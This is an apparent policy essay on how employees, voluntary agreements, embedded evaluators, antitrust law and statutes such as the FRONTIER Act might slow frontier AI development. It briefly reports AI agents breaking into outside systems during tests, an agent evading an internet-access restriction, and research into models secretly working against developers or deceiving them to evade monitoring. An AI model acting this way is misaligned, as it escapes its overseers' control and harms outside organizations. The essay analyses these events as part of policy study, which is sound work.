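Employees who think their company should stop training AI can refuse to do that work. Google's staff came close to this in 2018, when thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google let its Maven contract expire. But in 2024 it fired employees who protested against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in April 2026 it announced a classified contract with the Pentagon.

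Sofia Liguori, who had helped organize a demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office, responded to the announcement with a one-person "sick-out", HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Starting the next day, she used sick leave and vacation to stop working. She resigned in October, saying that the staff should have gone on strike.

The most effective threat by AI employees was made to reinstate a chief executive, not to pause AI development. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. They had jobs waiting there, and many stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed before a planned sale of employee shares. Staff can therefore overturn a company's decision in less than a week if nearly all of them agree and they have a financial reason to act,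 but supporters of a pause have neither that level of agreement nor that incentive.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues for organizing. American labor law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognized union. A company could normally fire researchers for striking over a danger to the whole world, but the law would probably protect a strike over the automation of their own jobs. The essay also argues that top researchers are so hard to replace that they scarcely need this protection.

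Such groups could also make agreements that their employers would find difficult to make. Suppose OpenAI's leaders want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because they expect Anthropic to build one if they don't. Staff at both companies could promise to strike if either company went ahead. Neither company would then have to fear falling behind the other. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this may be on the edge of what the law allows, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

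### What holds employees back

A few AI researchers have far more bargaining power than their colleagues. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A company will try very hard to keep these people, but it can replace most other employees, as Google showed in 2024. A strike therefore depends on a small number of people who benefit greatly from the race.

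Many AI researchers and employees receive part of their pay in shares. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million worth and expects a year's pause to reduce their value by a quarter. Supporting the pause would cost her $1 million, while everyone in the world would share the added safety, so each employee has a reason to leave the protesting to others. But an employee who has already sold enough shares to live on can afford to quit.

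Secrecy makes it harder to find allies. Employees can't freely describe an unreleased model to people at a rival company, so they can't easily find out whether those people are equally worried. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies also investigate leaks by checking how often each employee opened the leaked document, which catches people who kept reopening it while deciding whether to speak.

Employees also disagree about what they would strike against. Some of Mills's sources believe researchers will learn to control the strongest models, while others want training to end. Liguori thinks the danger lies in people's decisions to deploy AI without limits. She also thinks talk of rogue models lets managers avoid responsibility, so she and Coxon might never join the same strike.

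### When machines do the research

Even a well-organized strike will have less effect as AI takes over more of the work. If a company needs 1,000 people for its research and 900 of them strike, the remaining 100 can do a tenth of the work. If AI could do four-fifths of the work, the company would need only 200 people, so those 100 could keep half the research going. If AI could do nine-tenths, they could keep all of it going.

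The example assumes that the 100 can do whatever work is left. If one essential step needs one of the strikers, the strike still stops everything. Researchers could therefore keep most of their power while AI takes over one task after another, and then lose it abruptly when AI learns the last few.

By their own figures, the laboratories do not seem to have reached that point yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's AI model, Claude, had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. That resembles the middle case in the example, but writing code is only part of research. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising.

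OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help. The companies reported all these figures themselves, Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and both have reasons to impress investors. If the figures are roughly right, a mass refusal would still have seriously disrupted either company in late 2026.

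It is uncertain how long researchers' leverage will last. Astral Codex Ten warns that automation could start making researchers obsolete as soon as the following year. A credible threat to strike might hasten this by giving a company another reason to automate. Automation would also make disclosure less likely, because fewer people would see what happens in the company's research.

### Whether the letters of 2026 changed anything

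Defenders of letters can reply that letters do not depend on this kind of leverage. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed "Pacing the Frontier" because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In an assurance game, a developer can be somewhat reassured when its rival's chief scientist signs the same request. A letter also makes it easier for politicians and executives to support a slowdown, because opponents can't easily dismiss it as an idea from people who don't understand the technology.

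But a signature is weak evidence of what a company will do, since a developer that planned to cheat would sign too. Observers could learn more about Kokotajlo from his refusal, because he was prepared to lose nearly $2 million. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and the letter did not change that.

The letter made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down. In September, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, close to the access an employee has. Altman and Musk apparently agreed, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. By Curi's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had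 criticized, and the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Employees said they had helped bring about OpenAI's shift on regulation.

An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the pace of its technical progress drives its policy, and Curi's sources also mention growing political opposition to AI. The Hugging Face break-in happened less than three weeks before the letter and would have alarmed executives even if no one had signed it. So we can't tell from the timing alone how much employees contributed.

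There is some evidence that companies yield to criticism of a specific plan. Late in 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that would have taken several powers over AI away from the states. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, it promised to rewrite that part after fierce criticism online. He thought the promised changes were far from enough, but he believes companies respond to such pressure partly because they fear losing staff.

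Governments conceded much less. President Trump rejected a slowdown because China might catch up, and Beijing called the proposals fearmongering. In September Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models, but the procedure needed unanimous consent and Senator Rand Paul objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Later that month the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump, but it was voluntary. By early December several bills were circulating in Congress, but the Associated Press found no consensus on what a final law should contain.

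In 2026, employees probably helped change what their companies said and which laws they supported. Companies give up much less by making those changes than by halting a training run, and in November they were still arguing about whether to halt one. When Schulman signed the letter in July, he had asked for an intermediate step, in which the laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

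## Agreements between AI companies

The laboratories had been making promises about safety for three years when Schulman asked them to design ways to coordinate. Many of these were parallel pledges, in which each company announces a similar restraint without any obligation to the others. OpenAI made one on November 30, 2026, when it said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every other frontier developer to commit to the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the statement set no numerical threshold or timeline and named no enforcement body.

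"If-then" safety policies are more exact. A company names a dangerous ability and says what it will do once a model has it. For example, a company may promise that if a model could seriously help a novice build a biological weapon, it will withhold the model until it has better defenses against misuse and theft. Each company writes its own policy, though it may borrow from its rivals.

Companies that share standards test for the same dangers in the same way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly for this purpose, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The most far-reaching agreement would be a coordinated delay, in which rivals agree on when or how fast to build. No frontier developers have announced such an agreement, and it might be illegal.

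### How well companies kept the White House pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, with no penalties for breaking them. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders look for weaknesses in their models before release, to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following summer.

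*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on public evidence that they had met the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 52 per cent. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

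A company that scored zero may still guard its weights well, because the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed. But an outsider deciding whether to trust the company knows no more than the researchers did. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

The scores also don't show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. A company that was already testing its models before July 2023 got credit for continuing. To measure the effect, researchers would need to score the same companies before they signed, and similar companies that never signed.

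### Rewriting a promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish if-then policies before the next summit in February 2025. Each would set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. Several companies missed the deadline and faced no penalty.

Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023. It set a series of AI Safety Levels, each requiring stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever the safeguards fell behind, and to define level 4 by the time a model reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, without publishing the detailed "warning sign" tests for level 4 that it had originally promised. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic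 is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had not flagged the change in its main list of versions, though it discussed it in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole safety policy around published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic did not need anyone else's agreement to make this change, and the Seoul commitments, which it had also signed, gave no one the power to object.

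*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes a reasonable case for letting companies revise their promises. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic the following year, compares early if-then commitments to the rough first version of a product. He thinks a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades, so he would rather have companies try something imperfect, notice the problems and improve it. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

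His argument works well for a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but less well for the promise to pause. The new exception to that promise depends on Anthropic's competitive position, not on anything researchers have learned about the danger. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a developer that pauses alone hands the lead to somebody less careful, but that argument was just as good in 2023, when the company made the promise. A rival deciding how far to trust Anthropic to hold back now has to guess whether Anthropic thinks it is ahead.

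### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work, much of it involving reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks in simulated environments and is rewarded for success. That autumn, Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

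The table describes the two companies' pauses and the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic adopted in November.

| Measure | What stopped | What could continue | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until August 28 | Other training and existing products | OpenAI's statements |
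| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments, for several weeks; cybersecurity tests run with outsiders | Training in other environments | Anthropic's statements |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Work on less capable models | OpenAI's statements |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next major model, for at least six weeks | Smaller research projects and product releases | Amodei's essay and a stock-market filing |
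| Anthropic, waiting period | For 14 days after training, use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Use of the model in alignment, security and safety research | Amodei's essay |

The August pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after restarting its largest run. The September pause was broader and came after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which left the decision to the company.

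UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models because it wanted stronger security and better alignment first. The company said no incident had prompted the delay. It had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei acknowledged that smaller projects would make up for part of the delay, and said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

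Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The best evidence of a delay is a filing Anthropic made on October 26, before it sold shares to the public, which disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there could have led to lawsuits, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something. The filing doesn't show that the company would have been ready to start training in November.

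The 14 days are harder to check. Researchers might use a new model to find out why an older one ignores instructions, and the answer might also help them train a more capable successor. Anthropic decides whether this counts as safety work. Amodei allows in his essay that an evaluator could judge such cases, but according to Tech Trenches he doesn't say that anyone checks which jobs use the model during the two weeks, or publishes a record of them.

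### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator could check such claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was offering outsiders employee-like access at Anthropic and wanted every frontier developer to do the same. These evaluators would report incidents, verify that the company keeps its commitments, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank doesn't choose its supervisor or negotiate what the supervisor may publish.

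Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, had already tried a small version of this at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and kept their computers on the premises. They found several serious flaws. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

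In October, Anthropic gave six employees of the outside evaluator METR office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove narrowly defined information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

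METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrower investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity group SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing one chapter of a company risk report.

A separate METR study shows how much redactions can matter. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its researchers to see whether the company's progress had sped up. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speedup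 could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

He has a point, and publishing how close developers are to one another could also make them more reckless. An evaluator could avoid both dangers by confirming only that a training run has not begun. METR's staff at Anthropic may be well placed to do this for the postponed run, but they would need permission to check and to publish what they find.

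OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo got a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behavior, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it when used inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

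Apollo can see training data, internal records and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons, but not merely because it is unfavorable. The evaluators may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal chat. She suggested that someone without access to it would hardly count as an employee (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects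 to deepen the arrangement.

Evaluators also have trouble publishing what they learn in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a failed test. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of organizations and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

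METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to their models and credits for using them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The companies also choose their evaluators. A group that embarrasses a company might not be asked to evaluate its models again, which gives even an honest evaluator some reason to word its findings tactfully.

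### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and ensure that they do not break into other systems.
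- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signers did not settle on a common auditor or testing method but agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and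 police yourselves".

The accord is useful because a company with an internal team, an auditor and a board committee is less likely to miss a problem that one careless manager would overlook. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four evaluators. But none of these checks limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build it. The auditor reports to the board, and there is no duty to publish the findings. A board that learns of a serious danger can still decide that stopping would cost too much.

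The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a company that signed can withdraw as easily as Anthropic rewrote its policy.

### Racing to the top

Amodei argues that voluntary restraint can spread without enforcement, because once a company shows that responsible practices are compatible with success, competition will push its rivals to adopt them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he gives hiring as an example. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies that lost out. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar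 effect.

If being careful helps a company hire better staff, those staff make up for part of the speed it loses. This lowers what Askell and colleagues call exposure, meaning the harm to a company that is careful when its rivals are not. If the effect were large enough, a company would benefit from restraint even if its rivals did not join in.

There is some evidence that competition leads AI companies to match each other's safety practices. Other leading developers published safety policies after Anthropic did, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to evaluators on the day Amodei made it. But OpenAI's evaluators got less access than Anthropic's. A recruit or a journalist can easily check whether a company has embedded evaluators but will rarely know whether those evaluators can read its internal messages. So competition should work best on practices that outsiders can see and compare.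 It had less effect on delay. OpenAI published its statement about superintelligence on the day Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, but did not announce a matching delay.

Amodei admits there is a tension in the strategy, because a company's example influences its rivals more when it leads the field, but staying in the lead also speeds the field up. Zvi thinks the safety gains don't justify the acceleration. He argues that if the industry's best practices are still far from adequate, Anthropic is encouraging others to race toward superintelligence in exchange for safeguards that won't be good enough when they arrive. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this would work, though less powerfully.

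Tech Trenches complains instead that Anthropic chooses its own restraint, defines it and decides when it ends. The company picked a six-week delay, drew the line between safety work and capabilities work, and will judge whether its security is ready in January. Meanwhile, it released new models on September 22 and November 9. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have been unrelated to the essay, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a heavy loss.

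Anthropic's defenders can point to a larger sacrifice. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic will sometimes give up a good deal for safety. It had made no binding promise to do so, which is encouraging about its present leaders, but rivals can infer little about what it would do under new leaders or in a worse financial position. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

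### Why an agreement to slow down may be unlawful

Companies could make their restraint more dependable by promising it to one another, but American antitrust law makes this legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including bare agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction of output, in which case a safety justification would probably not make it lawful.

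The Supreme Court has rejected a safety defense before. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. In 1978 the Court ruled against the society, holding that courts may consider only how an agreement affects competition, and leaving Congress to decide whether competition itself is good for the public. A pacing agreement would face the same difficulty even under the rule of reason, because it would mainly protect people who are not customers.

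European law can also apply to agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. The case shows that an agreement about technical development can be illegal even if it doesn't involve prices. It differs from an agreement between AI companies to hold back something dangerous, because the carmakers held back something useful to the public.

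A company remains free to slow down by itself, but it takes on legal risk when it makes its restraint conditional on a rival's. In an assurance game, each player needs to hear the other say "I will wait if you will." If a rival accepts that offer, the acceptance gives a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove an agreement.

Six days after Amodei's September essay, subscribers to four AI services sued, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow development. They cited the company leaders' public replies to the essay and the employees' July letter. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not object to companies slowing down individually or asking the government for rules. The public replies look like weak evidence of a pact, because endorsing an essay doesn't commit anyone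 to a particular delay. A signed timetable would be much stronger evidence, and it could be expensive for the companies because successful private plaintiffs normally receive three times their losses. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month for six months, their losses would be $120 million and the damages $360 million.

Companies could reduce this risk a little by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a proposed plan. In 2020 the department cleared several drug companies this way to share information about manufacturing COVID-19 antibody treatments. That plan was meant to increase supply, so it was easier to approve than a plan to delay a product. A letter also doesn't stop customers, states or foreign regulators from suing. The department's acting antitrust chief said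 in April 2026 that he was open to "creative solutions" for AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). But in December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that officials had not replaced them after a public consultation that closed in May.

Companies could also work through a standards body that writes tests and thresholds, with each company deciding alone whether and when to follow them. Federal law gives registered research ventures and standards organizations some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. But the protection for standards organizations does not extend to the companies that take part in them. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed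 a standards meeting with new members to vote down approval of plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court later refused to grant them antitrust immunity. AI companies could similarly write a safety test that only their own models can pass.

Only Congress could fully protect an agreement on timing. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies don't need to wait for an exemption to start work. That is true of work on evaluators and testing, but less clearly true of a joint delay. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The administration called the bid "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep newcomers out. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful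 companies an exemption.

Congress could meet some of these objections by limiting an exemption to named safety measures, requiring a government official at every meeting, forbidding any discussion of prices or customers, and ending the exemption after a year or two. But the exemption would only permit companies to agree, so any developer that preferred to race could stay away, and the others would have to decide whether to wait for it. If a statute imposed the same delay on every developer, the companies would need no exemption, because obeying a law is not an agreement with a rival.

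## Writing a law that binds frontier developers

A statute binds even developers that would never have joined a voluntary agreement, and courts can punish those that violate the statute. Its drafters must decide which companies it covers, what those companies must do, who checks on them, who may stop a model and what the penalties are for a breach. Legislators in Europe and the United States have made these decisions differently.

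The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar transparency law, SB 315, in 2026. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Its most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026.

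### Whom to cover

Drafters want these laws to cover only the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so most of these laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach it in about twelve days. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, poses "systemic risk."

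A company can calculate its compute before training, so it knows whether the rules will apply. But the threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027 and about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2028. By then a developer could build an equally dangerous model without coming under the American laws.

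The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider efficiency improvements but lets them only raise the threshold, even though such improvements are usually a reason to lower it. This looks like a drafting mistake. The bill does count the compute used for later fine-tuning, and an emergency order against one model would also cover later models of any size that the same developer trained largely on the first model's outputs.

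A capability threshold would track the danger more closely than a compute threshold, but someone would have to test every candidate model to find out whether the law covered it. A company that wanted to avoid coverage would also have a reason to test badly. Compute therefore works better as a simple first filter, and test results can then determine how strict the duties are.

Lawmakers also use financial thresholds to spare small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act sets thresholds for both revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion, and a "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Because a developer has to meet both conditions, a laboratory that had spent $12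 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to publish a report with each new model and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. Dropping the revenue condition would close this gap.

### What to require

Anthropic at first asked legislators only for transparency. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real risks. If companies disclosed their tests and accidents, legislators could use the evidence to write a more precise law later, which was a sensible plan if they were willing to legislate twice.

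SB 53 is a law of this first kind. A large developer has to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It also has to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The company may change its framework, as Anthropic did with its safety policy in February 2026, but it has to publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would add minimum requirements set by the Department of Commerce, so a company could no longer comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

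The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition covers the most serious accidents and misuse, but not a feed that slowly changes what people believe or competition that gradually moves decisions to machines.

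Incident reports show regulators what goes wrong. SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident, while the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act give it 72 hours. The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the next month. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the EU Act covers.

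The AI Act defines a serious incident by the resulting harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks out of a test but does little damage may not qualify, even though a regulator would want to know about it. The FRONTIER Act also counts any loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, both of which can happen before anyone is hurt.

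### Who checks

A company may follow its framework perfectly and still be unsafe, because the framework is inadequate. The FRONTIER Act would use different people to check these two things. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to find out whether it had followed its framework. A very large developer would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a license from the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough. The process would run as follows:

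1. The IVO gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports at least every six months.
2. It sends its report to the company and the department at the same time.
3. The company has 14 days to describe what it will fix.
4. The IVO has another 7 days to say whether those fixes are adequate.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

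Under the second step, the company could not edit the report before the government saw it, which corrects a weakness of the evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic arranged for themselves. But the company would still choose and pay its IVO, which would give the IVO a reason to be lenient. The department could revoke the license of an IVO that approved inadequate precautions, though it might discover the mistake only after a disaster. It would be safer for the department to assign each company an IVO and pay the IVO from a fee on the industry.

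The standard that IVOs would apply is also questionable. The bill treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A 1 per cent chance of $20 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $200 billion, so a model with expected benefits of $300 billion would pass. But the people who bear the risk may get few of the benefits. Aviation regulators instead limit the probability of a catastrophic failure, however useful the airplane is.

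Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, would rather have the government review the most advanced models itself, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The obvious objection is that officials know less than the companies do, a general weakness of regulation that Amodei acknowledges. Representative Sam Liccardo goes further in *AI Doesn't Need Regulator, It Needs Referee*, from his office, arguing that traditional regulation cannot contain AI's risks because the laboratories themselves cannot predict or explain everything their models do.

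He is right that passing a test proves little about untested situations. But a failed test is still informative, since an inspector can see that a model helps design a weapon without understanding why. A larger problem is who will invent good tests. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports private verifiers over a government tester because "the tests don't exist yet". Competing firms may well develop them faster than an agency would. But Amuse on X warns that if only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months, the shortage will work like a ban. The bill would have Congress's auditors report on the supply of IVOs every year. A small government team that could repeat the private tests would give officials some knowledge of their own and make a lenient IVO easier to catch.

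### Who may stop a model

SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release, but the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Amodei's plan is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before airlines may fly them. An outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the release or reverse it. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, would not let the evaluator block a model, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

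The FRONTIER Act falls between these two proposals. A developer could release a model without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could challenge a final order in federal court. Without the power over internal use, a company could comply with a ban on release and keep using the model to build its successor.

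Under an FAA-style rule, a model whose safety is in doubt stays off the market until somebody shows it is safe enough, while the FRONTIER Act leaves it available until an official shows it is dangerous. An emergency order may be enough when customers reach the model only through the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off. But no order can recall published weights. A drafter could therefore require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, and rely on emergency orders in other cases.

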